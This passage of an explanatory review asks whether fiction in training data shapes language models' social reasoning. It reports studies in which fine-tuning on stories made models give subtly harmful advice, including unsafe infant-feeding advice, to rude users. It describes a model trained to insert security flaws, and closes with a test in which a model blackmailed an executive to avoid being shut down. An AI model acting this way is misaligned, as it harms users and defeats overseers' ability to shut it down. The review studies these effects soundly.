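Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that researchers would have to pretrain models on carefully chosen text that leaves out the standard false-belief stories to confirm where the "thinks" pattern came from. Similarly, to measure what novels contribute to a model's theory of mind, researchers have to vary the number of novels in its training data and keep everything else the same.

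## Training comparisons that vary how much fiction a model reads

Researchers have rarely compared the abilities of two models trained on the same amount of text, with novels included for only one. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, surveyed research on stories and language models and listed the effect of narrative in pretraining among the open questions. It still seems to be open in December 2026. Researchers have studied the effect of computer code far more. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, cite four studies of how changing the amount of code in the training data affects a model.

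For fiction, one experiment comes close, though it didn't test theory of mind.

### Two versions of BERT, one with novels

Roland and So trained two versions of BERT, a model Google developed in 2018. BERT fills in a hidden word using the words on both sides of it, instead of predicting the next word. They trained each version on 2 billion words, using only Wikipedia for one and replacing a quarter of the Wikipedia text with novels for the other.

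Roland and So used novels from the website Smashwords to recreate BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 novels with a lot of romance and fantasy. The first GPT learned from BookCorpus alone, and the original BERT learned from BookCorpus and Wikipedia. Roland and So kept Wikipedia in both versions because a model that read only novels would spend much of its training learning ordinary English, which it could have learned from any text.

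They then took passages that neither version had seen, hid the words one at a time, and had both versions fill them in.

| Test passages | Measure | Wikipedia only | Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Correct words | 65% | 63% |
| Wikipedia | Average penalty | 1.72 | 1.88 |
| Novels | Correct words | 54% | 66% |
| Novels | Average penalty | 2.38 | 1.66 |

The penalty works as it does in pretraining, so its fall from 2.38 to 1.66 on novels means the model's geometric average probability for the right word roughly doubled, from about 9% to 19%. On Wikipedia, that probability fell from about 18% to 15%.

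As expected, each version did better on the kind of text it had read more of. But the version with novels also predicted a couple of dozen words better even in Wikipedia articles, including "you", "he", "him", "she", "her", "them", "know", "want", "could", "would", "something" and "nothing". It did comparatively worse on personal names, and "Michelle" and "Ronnie" were among the five words with the largest gaps.

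To choose between "him" and "her", a model has to keep track of who is who. Roland and So therefore conclude that fiction improved BERT's understanding of people's identities across a passage. But the list also contains the euro sign, the pound sign and "scorer", so some of the differences may have little to do with what is special about fiction.

Next, Roland and So looked for the passages in unseen novels where training on other novels had helped the model most, and took the top passage from each of 50 authors. Every passage had several characters talking, touching each other or thinking. In one, a woman in a hospital bed sees a man clench his jaw and realises that he wants to argue. He gives in, but says he'll be back with dinner and asks, "What do you want?"

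Readers use theory of mind to follow a scene like this, but BERT may not need it to fill in the words. "What do you want?" is a common phrase, and a model could supply "want" without representing what either character is thinking. None of the tests required BERT to distinguish what someone believed from what was true. "Think" and "believe", the verbs that matter most for false beliefs, aren't on the list of improved words.

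The experiment also can't show that the gains came from fiction in particular. Unlike Wikipedia, novels have dialogue, informal language and people who address each other as "you". Film subtitles and forum arguments have these too, and might have produced the same gains. A third version of BERT, trained with forum posts in place of the novels, would have helped to settle this.

BERT is also old and small. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was trained on roughly ten thousand times as much text as either version, and with that much text, a model may learn how people talk about each other even without novels.

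### Stories outside the novels

Recent models are trained on plenty of fiction. According to Roland and So, Alex Reisner found in *The Atlantic* that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. Models also encounter stories outside books. Creative writing made up only 1.9% of the 200 billion tokens of web text that Wettig and colleagues classified, while personal blogs made up 22.9%.

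In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) made the first detailed measurement of narrative in a large training corpus. They studied Dolma, an open collection of 3 trillion tokens from books, news, social media and other sources. They scored passages on 11 features rather than sorting them into stories and non-stories. The features include how central a character's thoughts and motives are, how far the passage presents events from one character's perspective, and whether one event causes the next.

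The researchers scored about 400 passages by hand and had a language model score another 25,000. They then trained two small classifiers to imitate those scores and ran them on about 13 million passages. The narrative features were spread unevenly across sources, topics and formats, and individual sources contained very different kinds of text. One example is a web passage about a nervous job applicant whose hands start shaking at the size of the interview panel. Although it isn't from a novel, it has a character, a perspective and a sequence of events.

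Removing all the books from a corpus like Dolma still leaves many stories in. If a model trained without the books does just as well at social reasoning, it may have learned the same things from people's accounts of their own lives. This matters because Mar expects human readers to benefit from narrative whether or not it is fiction.

Johnson and colleagues' method isn't suited to counting how many of these stories involve a false belief, because their passages are only three sentences long. A story like Sally's usually takes longer than that, since she has to put something down, leave, miss a change and come back. They also deliberately chose more narrative passages than a random sample would contain, so their collection doesn't directly show what share of Dolma is narrative.

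### Adding and removing books

Researchers have often tested how books in general affect a model. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), a model did better on a reading test drawn largely from fiction when its training data included a corpus of books. Training on news-like text raised a model's score on a test about news articles from 68.16 to 73.72. Models tend to do better on tests that resemble their training data. If a model trained on more novels did better on a theory of mind test made of brief stories, the reason might just be that it was more used to stories.

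*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) removed one source at a time from a large corpus and trained a model on the rest. Removing books or either of two collections of web pages lowered average performance the most, even though books made up only 6.9% of the data. The tests consisted of factual questions about subjects such as biomedicine, and the experiment removed all books together, so it can't show what the novels contributed.

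The effect might also come from variety. Removing the larger web collection hurt the models' answers to academic questions much more than removing the academic texts did. Books cover many subjects in many styles and might help for that reason, even if their plots and characters make no difference.

Removing books, or either web collection, from the training data caused the largest falls both in how much toxic text the models produced and in how well they recognised it. Books seem to have made the models better at identifying toxic text but also more likely to write it. Adding fiction to improve a model's understanding of people could likewise make its behaviour worse.

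The clearest comparison of fiction with other books comes from Norway, where the government wanted to know how much authors' work contributes to language models so it could decide how to compensate them. The National Library of Norway supplied nearly every book in Norwegian for the study, *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model without the copyrighted books and newspapers, then trained nine copies of it further, each on a different subset, including one of 117,319 fiction books and another of 359,979 non-fiction books.

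Training on books and newspapers together tended to improve performance, but adding fiction seemed to make it worse. This is a negative result for fiction as general training material, but weaker evidence about theory of mind, because none of the nine skills tested was reasoning about other people's beliefs. The skills included translation, summarization, world knowledge and grammar. A truthfulness test measured whether a model avoids common misconceptions, not whether it would lie.

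The comparison may also have put the fiction model at a disadvantage. Every copy had the same number of extra training steps, but the fiction subset had 5.3 billion words and the non-fiction subset had 12.4 billion. The fiction model would therefore have trained on each of its books more than twice as often as the non-fiction model did, and repeated text is usually less useful than new text.

### Social questions and the mix of web text

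Wettig and colleagues came closer to measuring social reasoning, although they weren't studying fiction. They sorted web pages by topic and format, then trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on different mixtures of these categories. One of their nine tests was Social IQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, such as why someone did something or how another person will feel about it.

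The researchers designed most of the mixtures to improve scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or HellaSwag, a test of common sense. They also tried FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext, two automatic filters that select pages likely to be good training data. Since they reported how much creative writing each mixture contained, readers can compare that amount with the Social IQa scores.

| Training mixture | Creative writing | Social IQa | Average of all nine tests |
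|---|---|---|---|
| Web text as found | 1.9% | 49.9% | 51.6% |
| Formats chosen for MMLU | 0.4% | 50.6% | 52.2% |
| Formats chosen for HellaSwag | 1.0% | 48.7% | 52.7% |
| Formats chosen for both | 0.3% | 47.4% | 53.4% |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 1.3% | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| DCLM-fasttext filter | 5.4% | 50.7% | 55.1% |

The mixture with the most creative writing has the highest Social IQa score, but a mixture with almost none scores only a tenth of a point lower. All the scores are within about three points of each other, and differences of this size could be partly due to chance. The mixtures also differ in much more than their share of creative writing. For example, choosing formats for MMLU raised academic writing from 2.7% of the text to 16.8%.

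So these results are not good evidence for or against the idea that creative writing improves social reasoning. But they show that social reasoning can get worse while a model improves overall. With formats chosen for both tests, the average rose by 1.8 points while Social IQa fell by 2.5. A developer who chooses training data by its effect on general knowledge and common sense might not notice the drop in social reasoning.

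### Models that read about as much as a child

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train the best language model on no more text than a child might encounter, so it is well suited to comparing storybooks with other language. The organisers' 100-million-word corpus was about 9% children's books and 5% speech addressed to children, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. Much of the rest was other transcribed speech. In the smaller of the two main tracks, entrants get only 10 million words.

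In *What Should Baby Models Read?* (2024), researchers trained small models on different kinds of text, including:

- CHILDES, which consists of transcripts of conversations with young children
- TinyStories, a set of short, simple stories written by a language model
- books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older works

The models were tested on grammar, basic knowledge about the world, and general language understanding. On the first two, models trained on CHILDES did poorly at every size, and those trained on TinyStories didn't do very well either. Models trained on the Gutenberg books did better. TinyStories was effective for general language understanding, so the best choice of text depends on what a researcher wants the model to do.

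TinyStories and many of the Gutenberg books are narrative, so narrative alone can't explain the gap between them. The researchers attribute it to the books' more complicated language and storylines. If that complexity also helped models learn theory of mind, stories simplified for teaching might be less useful than ordinary novels, but neither test was designed to measure it.

Speech to children has also done badly as training data in the competition. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes that the winner of the 10-million-word track in the third challenge used none. This need not conflict with the evidence that conversation helps children more than listening does, because a model reading a transcript can't take part in the conversation. The words are also often short and repetitive, and the competition mostly rewards other skills.

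A fair comparison also has to match the amount of text. For *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024), researchers used about 29 million words of each kind of text, including conversations with children, artificial dialogues, Wikipedia and film subtitles. They kept the children's replies because the adults' half of a conversation makes little sense alone. The same design would work for storybooks and a theory of mind test if models of this size could pass one.

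### Too small to show an effect

Models that are small or trained on little text probably can't learn to track false beliefs. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested two families of models on false-belief stories at many points during pretraining. The Pythia models, which were trained on about a tenth as much text as the OLMo 2 models, performed at chance at every size. The smallest OLMo 2 model tested didn't improve either, despite its larger training set. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and only late in pretraining.

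A model therefore seems to need both enough capacity and enough text to start passing these tests, and a BabyLM model has neither. If researchers trained one BabyLM model on storybooks and another on recipes, both would probably score near chance on the false-belief questions, so the comparison couldn't show whether storybooks help.

This also makes it hard to find the best amount of fiction by trial and error. To choose their mixtures, Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on random ones and used the results to predict which mixture would do best. The method worked well for MMLU and HellaSwag because the researchers could measure small changes in the probability of the right answer. On false-belief questions, the answers of such small models may be unrelated to what anyone in the story knows, so there might be nothing to improve. Testing larger models would take far more computing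 time. The Norwegian team used 270,000 hours of processor time to train 17 models with 7 billion parameters each.

Rivière and colleagues also asked the 13-billion-parameter model about plain facts. It generally learned to report where an object was before it learned to predict where someone would look for it, as one would expect if it used facts about the scene to work out beliefs. But it made strange mistakes on stories such as one in which David leaves wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. When the last sentence of such a story began "Marta thinks", the model tended to favour the original location, although Marta had moved the object herself. It also struggled to say who had put the object in the original location.

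A comparison of models trained with and without novels would need factual questions like these, because novels might improve a model's ability to follow several characters and objects through a long text. That could raise its false-belief scores without any improvement specific to beliefs.

### Tracing an answer back to the training text

Researchers can also study an existing model to find which training passages made a particular answer more likely. The obvious test is to remove a passage, retrain the model and see whether the answer becomes less likely, but repeating this for every passage in a corpus of trillions of tokens is impractical.

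Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Suppose a model says that Ruth will look for her chocolate in the piano. The researchers calculate which small changes to the network's numbers would make "piano" more likely, and call this direction *a*. They then calculate how training on one passage would change the same numbers, which gives a second direction, *b*. The estimated influence of the passage is

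*a* · *H*⁻¹ · *b*

where *H* describes how sharply the model's average penalty rises when its numbers move in each direction. If the two directions agree, the passage made "piano" more likely. If they are opposed, it made "piano" less likely.

*H* has a row and a column for every adjustable number in the network, so the full calculation takes too much computation for large language models. *Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and colleagues, 2026) describes two newer methods. TrackStar, from 2024, compares directions like *a* and *b* efficiently enough for models with billions of parameters. MAGIC, from 2025, works backwards through all of training to estimate what would have happened without a given passage.

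Ruis and colleagues (2024, cited in Wettig et al.) used influence functions to find the documents that matter for factual knowledge and mathematical reasoning. Researchers could use the same method on false-belief questions and count how many of the most influential passages came from novels, forum posts or psychology textbooks. If most of those passages described the Sally-Anne task, that would be good evidence for memorisation.

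A list of influential passages would still be hard to interpret if the ability came from millions of stories that each contributed a little, so it may be better to study kinds of sentence than single documents. Brazilek and colleagues did this for texts about animal welfare, testing which features of the language changed how a model later reasoned. A similar study could compare stories that only mention a character's mistaken belief with stories that also explain its cause. This difference mattered in mothers' talk to their children.

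A third approach is to look inside a model for representations of narrative. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), researchers disabled such representations and measured the effect on several tests. In one, the model had to choose the right ending for a story, and in another it had to answer questions about personal blog posts. Questions about elementary science served as a comparison. This method can help show whether models have mechanisms specific to stories, but not whether they acquired them from novels or from blogs.

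### Training on theory of mind stories

Researchers have also trained models on stories written to exercise theory of mind instead of on novels. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) had concluded that social intelligence didn't emerge automatically from pretraining, and suggested selecting data more carefully as one remedy. Models have improved a lot since then, but the suggestion is still worth testing.

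For *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024), researchers wrote a program that generates difficult stories about who knows what, then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on them. On each of five existing theory of mind tests, the model improved or did about as well as before. Its score for general knowledge and reasoning fell from 69% to 67%.

They then trained five models on different mixtures of stories, in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% had at least one question that required theory of mind. The models needed a high proportion of these stories to do well on ToMi, an older false-belief test. All five had practised answering questions about stories, so that practice can't explain the difference. This is some of the best evidence that what a model learns depends on whether its stories involve minds. But ToMi resembles the training stories, so the result doesn't show how far the benefit extends.

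Sarangi and Salam (2025) tested this in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and received 1 point for a right answer and 0.1 for using the required format. The training questions came from three collections: *Explore Theory of Mind*, which uses stories; Hi-ToM, which tests nested beliefs; and FANToM, which uses conversations that people join and leave, missing parts. They trained seven copies of the model, one for each possible combination of the three collections.

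| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| FANToM, two-option questions | 27% | 92% |
| Hi-ToM | 44% | 83% |
| *Explore Theory of Mind* stories | 58% | 85% |
| FANToM, listing who knows something | 43% | 41–46% |
| OpenToM | 59% | 57–62% |

In the first three rows, the model had trained on questions of the same kind, and its scores rose sharply. The last two rows give the range for all seven copies on tests that none had trained on, where scores hardly changed. The FANToM result is especially informative because the conversations were of the same kind and only the form of the question differed. A model that had learned to track what each person heard should have been able to list who heard a given piece of information.

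Some scores fell. After training only on the *Explore Theory of Mind* stories, the model got 14.5% of the two-option FANToM questions right, down from 27%.

The results on Hi-ToM suggest that the model may have learned a shortcut instead. Before training, it did worse on questions about three or four layers of belief than on those about one. After training on one to three layers, it got 73% of the one-layer questions right and 94% of the four-layer questions, which it had never practised. People find extra layers harder, so the model probably wasn't working through them one at a time. You et al. found that most four-layer questions in Hi-ToM have the same answer as some simpler question, which would have given the model a shortcut. When Sarangi and Salam trained another copy only on four-layer questions, its score on one-layer questions dropped from 66% to 35%.

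This evidence comes from one fairly small model and 900 training questions per collection. A team led by Yi-Long Lu reported more positive results from similar training in 2025, and larger models might learn something more general. Reinforcement learning on puzzles is also very different from reading novels. It rewards only the final answer, so a model can learn any trick that gets the answer right. Because the puzzle stories follow a few templates, a trick that works on one is more likely to work on the next than it would be with novels.

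Even so, OpenToM's stories are also based on the Sally-Anne task, and training on hundreds of similar questions still made almost no difference. Sarangi and Salam also didn't test whether the training affected the model's honesty. Ding and colleagues tested this in three-year-olds by teaching them about false beliefs and then playing the candy game with them again.

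## Experiments on what models take from human characters in stories

Researchers can test whether stories change how an assistant behaves by training it on stories about people and then talking to it about something else. *Story Imprinting* (2026) did this with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, and Kimi K2.6, a newer model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

A language model wrote the stories by first producing a dialogue between two people, usually with one asking the other for advice, and then adding narration around it. The names, places and topics varied, but one type of character always had the same unusual habit or attitude. In most of the experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the models on these stories, each paired with a request for a story that never mentioned this trait.

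The researchers then tested the models in ordinary conversations unrelated to stories, often with another language model playing the user. The training included no instruction to behave like the characters, whereas in several of the honesty experiments with children, an adult asked the child to be like George Washington.

### Bad advice after an insult

In one experiment, the stories show a helper advising someone on an everyday matter, such as planning a trip. In some stories, the person asking for advice suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. In the others, both people stay polite and the advice stays good. The researchers made three sets of 6,000 stories, with harmful advice in none of the stories in one set, 100 (1.7%) in another and 2,000 (33.3%) in the third.

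The test conversations covered new and more serious topics, including medicine, finance and home safety. After training on the set with 100 harmful stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on the harmless set, it did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations. The stories had changed the model's social disposition but hadn't erased what it knew about safety, since it still gave polite users safe advice. A developer who tested it only with polite users would have missed the change.

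However, a model might also give worse advice after an insult because it is backing down to please an angry user. Kimi K2.6 sometimes did this even before the researchers trained it on any stories, so they ran a stricter test in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice and the user presented a safe and an unsafe option neutrally. For example, a user mentions having an eight-month-old son, later insults the model's writing style, and then asks whether to stir banana into the boy's oatmeal or honey, which can give babies botulism.

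In this test, GPT-4.1 almost never recommended the unsafe option after training on 100 harmful stories. After 2,000, it did so in 8.4% to 64.4% of cases, depending on the question. This is good evidence that a large share of harmful stories can corrupt GPT-4.1, but the striking result from 100 stories may partly reflect a model giving in to an angry user.

Kimi K2.6 was easier to influence. In the open conversations, it gave rude users harmful advice 18.6% of the time after training on 100 harmful stories and 59.9% after 2,000. In the stricter test, it chose the unsafe option in 3.2% to 21.5% of cases after 100 stories. But even the version trained only on harmless stories gave rude users the wrong answer to one question 12.6% of the time. The version trained on 2,000 harmful stories sometimes gave unsafe advice to polite users too, so it was less consistent than GPT-4.1 in reserving that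 advice for rude users.

### Preferences shown only in body language

Another experiment tested whether a model picks up attitudes that the characters never state. In these stories, a helper either explains something about spreadsheets or comforts someone after a loss. The helper always does the job well and never says which kind of task they prefer. Only the narration gives hints, such as fingers that pause mid-keystroke when a colleague asks about formulas. The researchers removed stories in which the narrator named a preference outright, using two language models to find them.

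Researchers fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 on 4,000 of these stories and asked it to choose between pairs of tasks. The table gives the average probability of each choice.

| Training stories | Spreadsheets over emotional support | Logic puzzles over finding comforting books or other media |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Helper shows no attitude | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets and dislike emotional support | 66% | 61% |
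| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets and like emotional support | 16% | 32% |

The tasks in the last column never appeared in the stories, so the preference spread to new tasks, although the stories about disliking spreadsheets had little effect on those tasks. The researchers got similar results with Latin and botany. Kimi K2.6 chose Latin 81% of the time after stories in which the helper seemed to like it and 22% of the time after stories in which the helper seemed to dislike it. The model also became more likely to choose Ancient Greek over zoology.

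GPT-4.1 chose spreadsheets 67% of the time after training on stories whose characters liked them, and 19% after stories whose characters disliked them. It had chosen them 24% of the time before this training, and stories that showed no attitude also lowered this figure substantially. Comparing a trained model only with the original could therefore misstate the effect of the characters' attitudes.

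People use theory of mind to infer from a pause or a stiff posture that someone dislikes a task. If the model did something similar, it did more than copy the characters, because it then turned the attitude it inferred into an explicit choice that none of them ever made.

A simpler explanation is that the model learned to associate spreadsheets with unpleasantness because the stories surround them with unpleasant descriptions, without attributing a dislike to anyone. The researchers kept passages that conveyed the feeling through the mood of the room rather than the helper's body. To separate these explanations, they could test stories in which the person asking for help flinches instead of the helper.

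### Bees, crows and resemblance

Novels contain many kinds of people, so it matters which of them influence a model most. To find out, the researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on 8,000 stories. Half feature a friendly, helpful adviser, and half feature a dismissive one who wants the conversation to end. In half of each group, someone forbids the adviser to do something, and the adviser starts bringing up an animal for no reason. The helpful advisers talk about bees and the dismissive ones about crows.

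If a user asks for a dinner suggestion but rules out lasagna, and the model replies with facts about bees, it almost certainly learned to do this from the stories. The researchers also trained models with the animals swapped, in case one was easier to learn than the other.

The assistant adopted the helpful adviser's animal in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive adviser's in about 10%. The helpful adviser also had more influence than a sarcastic adviser, an adviser who gave harmful advice, and a colleague who asked as many questions as they answered. The gap was smallest, about 30% versus 20%, when the other character was a polite person asking for help. The researchers use the term "affinity effect" for the assistant's tendency to take more from characters who resemble it.

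They then made the assistant dismissive with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. The assistant now mostly brought up the dismissive adviser's animal. The model had therefore learned both habits, and which one it showed depended on the character it was playing.

Resemblance may matter to children too, since in one experiment they shared more after a story about people but not after one about animals. For the assistant, a character's manner seems to matter more than whether the character is human. In preliminary experiments, stories about AI systems did not influence it significantly more than stories about people did.

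Fine-tuning a model to tell stories in its replies might make it unusually likely to carry the characters' habits into later conversations, so the researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, which had been pretrained but not post-trained, on the plain text of the stories. They then used sample dialogues to get it to play either a helpful assistant or Fred, an irritable man who would rather be watching television. The model adopted more of the helpful characters' habits when playing the assistant, and more of the sarcastic and dismissive characters' habits when playing Fred.

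This is closer to how a model learns from novels in pretraining. But when the researchers mixed the stories with text resembling ordinary pretraining data, the habits carried over much less. In a real training run, any one type of story would make up a far smaller share of the text.

Stories about people may also affect assistants in real pretraining. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used influence functions to study an answer in which an assistant said it didn't want to be shut down. As *Story Imprinting* recounts, one of the most influential training documents was about a person struggling to survive in the desert.

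### Characters from famous universities

An assistant clearly resembles a polite adviser. To look for less obvious resemblances, the researchers had a model write stories in which small details, such as a sweatshirt or mug, suggest where the adviser went to university. They left the university's name blank until the stories were written, then filled in either an elite university such as Yale or a less prestigious one such as Wichita State, so that the model could not give the Yale graduates better jobs or cleverer advice.

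In these stories, the advisers bring up otters or octopuses when someone says they are confused. GPT-4.1 adopted the elite advisers' animal in 49.6% of conversations and the other advisers' in 21.7%. The elite advisers had more influence in all six versions of the experiment, but the gap ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points. With Kimi K2.6, the gap was large under two training settings (44.7% versus 13.0% in one) and close to zero under a third.

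The researchers also tested moral beliefs, using stories in which one character argues either for protecting future generations or for helping people alive today. They asked GPT-4.1 open questions and had it choose between fictional charities.

| Training stories | Open answers that favour the future | Probability of choosing the future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
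| Elite characters argue for the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters argue for the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

The elite characters influenced both measures. But for the charities, merely training on an even mixture of both arguments had a much larger effect, raising the probability from 16.3% to 69.2%. The reason can't be determined from this experiment, but stories that give two sides of an argument equal space may change a model's views.

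One explanation for the university effect is that the model represents the assistant as similar to graduates of elite universities, perhaps because the assistant is an expert in many technical subjects. When the researchers asked ChatGPT where it would have gone to university, it often answered MIT. Another explanation is that models give more weight to prestigious sources. *Story Imprinting* cites evidence against this from a 2025 experiment by Slocum and colleagues, in which a source's credibility had little effect on whether models adopted a claim. But Slocum and colleagues didn't train a model on two competing groups of characters.

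### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on the website of Claude's developer, Anthropic, offers a broader explanation of why assistants might behave like people in stories. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, because this helps it predict text such as the story of Ruth's chocolate, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

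If this is right, every example of the assistant's behaviour is evidence of what kind of character it is. The reasoning resembles Bayes' rule. For two possible characters, A and B,

odds of A over B after an example = odds before × (probability that A would respond this way ÷ probability that B would)

In one experiment, a model trained to slip security flaws into code without being asked also said that it wanted to harm people. A malicious programmer is more likely than a helpful one to do this, so the training shifts the odds towards a malicious assistant. When users in the training examples asked for the flaws, the model did not become broadly malicious. A helpful programmer would also comply with that request, so the ratio in the formula would be close to 1. Marks and colleagues compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully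 in the school play.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions in a model's internal states that correspond to character traits formed early in pretraining, and that adding them to the post-trained model still changed its behaviour. Marks and colleagues also cite *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which found that models represent the assistant in a similar way to helpful human professionals, and that part of this pattern existed before post-training.

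A commenter on *the persona selection model*, a LessWrong post about the theory, objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, and the theory's supporters could have cited this if the model had stayed harmless. One of the authors replied that the flaws in the training examples looked deliberate. The commenter is right that successful predictions made in advance would be stronger evidence.

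*Story Imprinting* argues that its results complicate the theory. When a user asks for a story about an adviser who takes revenge, a kind assistant and a cruel one could both write it, so the ratio in the formula is close to 1 and the story should reveal little about the assistant. Yet training on such stories changed how the assistant behaved. The bee result is also hard to explain with the theory, because fine-tuning can't select a character that was absent from pretraining, and pretraining is unlikely to have included a helpful person who talks about bees whenever someone forbids something.

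But the results conflict more with the idea of selection than with the idea that the assistant is a character. The assistant takes more from people who resemble it, which would be hard to explain unless the model represents it partly in the terms it uses for people. The stories may have changed what the model expects of helpful people in general, and so of the assistant too. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their theory explains.

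The researchers suggest that if the model's internal state after an insult in a conversation is similar enough to its state after an insult in the stories, the same behaviour follows. They don't specify how to measure this similarity, so for now the explanation adds little to the observation that resemblance matters.

### Stories without plots

The researchers say their stories have no clear plot and aren't meant to resemble novels or typical short stories. In one, a woman wants a torn jacket mended, and the man at the counter tries to send her elsewhere and then talks about bees. Mar and Oatley think fiction helps readers foresee what happens when strong motives conflict, but the experiments hardly test that. They therefore can't show whether a novel such as *Middlemarch* would make a model wiser or kinder.

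These experiments also provide little evidence about moral tales, which usually show what happens to people who behave badly. In the stories with harmful advice, the narration never comments on what the helper does. A novelist would be more likely to show the harm, or have a friend find out and break off contact. Consequences in stories seem to influence some children, though findings differ on whether rewards or punishments work better. Nobody knows yet whether a model would learn less from the helper's revenge if the story showed the helper regretting it.

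If a character's resemblance to the assistant also matters in pretraining, a kind, knowledgeable doctor in a novel who lies to patients might affect the assistant's honesty more than a murderer in the same novel does. But the doctor would be one of an enormous number of characters in the pretraining data, many of whom behave differently.

### Stories in the prompt

A developer can also put a story in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. This doesn't change the numbers in the network, so the story has no effect on later conversations that don't include it. In *Story Imprinting*, training changed the network itself, and the habits appeared in conversations that contained no story, which is closer to how a child remembers a book after reading it.

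Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Stories*, tested whether stories in a prompt make models cooperate. Four copies of Llama 3.1 70B played a game with five rounds. In each round, every player received ten tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The program multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally among the players, so a player who contributed *t* tokens earned

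10 − *t* + 1.5 × (total contributions) ÷ 4

A player gets back only 0.375 of each token they contribute, so they earn the most in a single round by keeping everything. But if all four players contribute everything, each earns 15 tokens per round instead of 10.

The researchers gave each copy a summary of a story before the first round. In the prompt, they told it that its mother had read it this story every night and that the story influenced its behaviour. This is much like an adult asking a child to be like George.

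| Prompt | Share of tokens contributed | Share contributed when a fourth player always gave nothing | Average total earnings in groups with mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to maximise own reward | 48% | 50% | 90.9 |
| No story | 55% | 49% | 73.8 |
| Two nonsense stories | 66–72% | 60% | 68.4–70.7 |
| Eight stories about cooperation | 71–96% | 55–72% | 63.6–68.2 |

When all the players had the same prompt, seven of the eight cooperative stories increased contributions more than either nonsense story did. The most effective was about an old man and his sons. But the nonsense stories also increased contributions, and a summary of the *Odyssey* did no better than one of them. The cooperative stories lost most of their advantage over the nonsense stories when one player never contributed.

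In the mixed groups, each player received a random prompt, and those with cooperative stories earned the least. In this game, anyone who contributes more than the other players earns less than they do, so the low earnings, which Großmann and colleagues describe as a reversal of the effect, don't mean the stories stopped encouraging cooperation.

The cooperative stories contain many words about teamwork, and Großmann and colleagues caution that the model may be responding to those words rather than to the narrative. They don't interpret the results as evidence that stories affect models the way stories affect people.

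Models may also recognise the purpose of this kind of experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) gave six recent models the instructions from simulated social experiments and asked what each experiment was for. The models were right in 65.2% of cases overall, and in about 91% for games about shared resources. A model that recognises a test of cooperation may cooperate because that seems to be the expected answer. Llama 3.1 is older than these six models, but the purpose is fairly obvious when a prompt presents a story about teamwork as an influence on behaviour.

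Just giving a game a fictional setting seems to have less effect. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) recast a similar game as a community project in which the players were community members making investments. A Llama model contributed an average of 18.8 of its 20 tokens, compared with 18.7 under the original instructions. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed moderately more than before but still tended to keep its tokens. The researchers ran the community version only once, so they could have missed a small effect.

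Stories in a prompt can also make a model's moral judgements worse. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) gave models negative stories before a set of moral questions. Accuracy fell in most models, though those with stronger safety training were generally more stable. But the questions test moral judgement rather than behaviour, and the two did not match in the Romanian preschoolers.

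## Training models on stories and documents about well-behaved AI

The characters in *Story Imprinting* were mostly people. Other researchers have trained models on stories about well-behaved AI systems and on other synthetic documents, which a language model writes as training data. They hope the assistant will behave like the AI in these texts. Four research programmes published results in 2026, and they disagree about how well this works.

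### Blackmail and science fiction

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes an Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4 monitors a fictional company's email and learns that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

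Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for such behaviour in their technical post *Teaching Claude Why*. Post-training might have rewarded it by accident, training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect, or post-training might have left a gap. They favour the third explanation. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools to act with. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in that story to do.

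They think the model most likely learned these expectations from science fiction. Publicly, Anthropic blamed a broader source, "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

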